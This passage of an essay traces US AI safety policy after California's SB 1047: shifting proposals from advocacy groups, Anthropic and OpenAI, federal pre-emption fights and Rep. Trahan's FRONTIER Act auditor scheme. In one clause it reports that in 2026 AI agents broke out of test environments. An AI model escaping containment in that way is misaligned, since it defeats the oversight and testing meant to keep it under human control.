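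The lack of a sponsor explains Green-Lowe's behaviour better than funders' preferences do. The Center was short of money while it rewrote its bill and had a motive to look realistic, but Green-Lowe never learned what his would-be funders wanted. He did know that he couldn't find a member of Congress to introduce the first bill, so he had to change either the bill or his hopes for it. He found no sponsor for the second bill either.

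From the New World gives a more hostile explanation, arguing that the fight over SB 1047 taught effective altruists to hide an unpopular message about extinction behind talk of terrorism and national security. It quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, as saying that other groups agree with it but "in public, they say the watered-down version of the message". Green-Lowe's account of the blank stares partly supports this, although he said openly that he was asking for less than he would have liked. The timing doesn't fit Gladstone, which had framed its plan around national security from the start because a nonproliferation office was paying for it.

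Some people had wanted transparency all along. The 2023 white paper already proposed registration and reporting alongside licensing, and SB 1047 required published safety plans and incident reports. These parts remained when governors removed the contested ones. In October 2024, two weeks after the veto of SB 1047, Dean W. Ball, who had opposed the bill, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had warned publicly about catastrophe, published a joint proposal for transparency rules in TIME. Neither had to abandon his view of the risk, because transparency can be a low-burden way to find out whether the danger is exaggerated and a source of early warning if it isn't.

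### Advocates who asked for more

The Future of Life Institute did not soften its demands after the spring of 2024. Its *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), published that June, asked for licences, auditors with the authority to prohibit a release, and a requirement that developers prove their systems suitable. It also asked for thorough testing of advanced open models in secure environments and for developers to take all reasonable measures against retraining for illegal purposes, but it did not ask for a ban on open weights.

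Its example thresholds had the same fault as Gladstone's. A model would have needed a licence for distribution if it exceeded any of several figures, including 10^25 FLOP, 100 billion parameters or 2 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training data. Meta had trained even the smallest Llama 3 model, which runs on a good laptop, on about 15 trillion tokens. By October 2025 the institute had gone further than in 2024 and was organising a public statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public supported it.

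Other groups moved the same way in 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had worked on the California proposals a year earlier. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) argued that insurance could complement clear liability law but not replace it. LawAI reports that in 2026 Arnold said voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient". He asked for compulsory incident reports, power to investigate serious cases and more visibility into how companies use models internally.

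Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) shifted further. In 2025 Green-Lowe described it as a group that concentrated on moderate bills, such as funding for the government's standards agency. By August 2026 ARI wanted a federal regulator to set minimum safety standards that could be raised but never lowered. Chilson had objected to the same restriction in the Center's 2024 bill. Unlike the Center's bill, ARI's whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

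Anthropic's change is more striking because Jack Clark had opposed licensing in 2023, arguing that it picked winners. Khan writes that in June 2026 the company proposed a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. OpenAI's blueprint would also have required testing before release, but the testers could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the testers missed their deadline.

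OpenAI also wanted Congress to pass a national law modelled on the three state laws and override them. It had fought SB 1047 two years earlier, so transparency rules had become something it would settle for. Khan warned that if Congress cancelled the state laws before federal officials had working tests, developers would for a time face neither state rules nor federal tests. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, could have the same effect, since it might pre-empt all three state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft copied the states' fines of $1 million to $3 million, as IAPP's *A view from DC* notes.

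Many opponents of SB 1047 never accepted the compromise. In 2025 some politicians and lobbyists pushed for a ten-year federal moratorium on most state AI laws, which failed in Congress a few months before Newsom signed SB 53. That November, the super PAC Leading the Future picked its first target, Alex Bores, an assemblyman running for Congress who had sponsored RAISE.

In July 2026 Trahan introduced her own bill, which went beyond transparency. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a system where the government licenses the auditors, not the models. Each very large developer would have to retain a licensed auditor and give it unredacted records at any time. An auditor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to a cabinet secretary, who could issue an emergency order. This resembles the Center's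 2025 design for private audits backed by emergency powers, though there is no sign that Trahan's office took it from there. The Center's emergency powers, Trahan's emergency orders and Anthropic's power to reverse a deployment would all do little about weights that a developer had already published.
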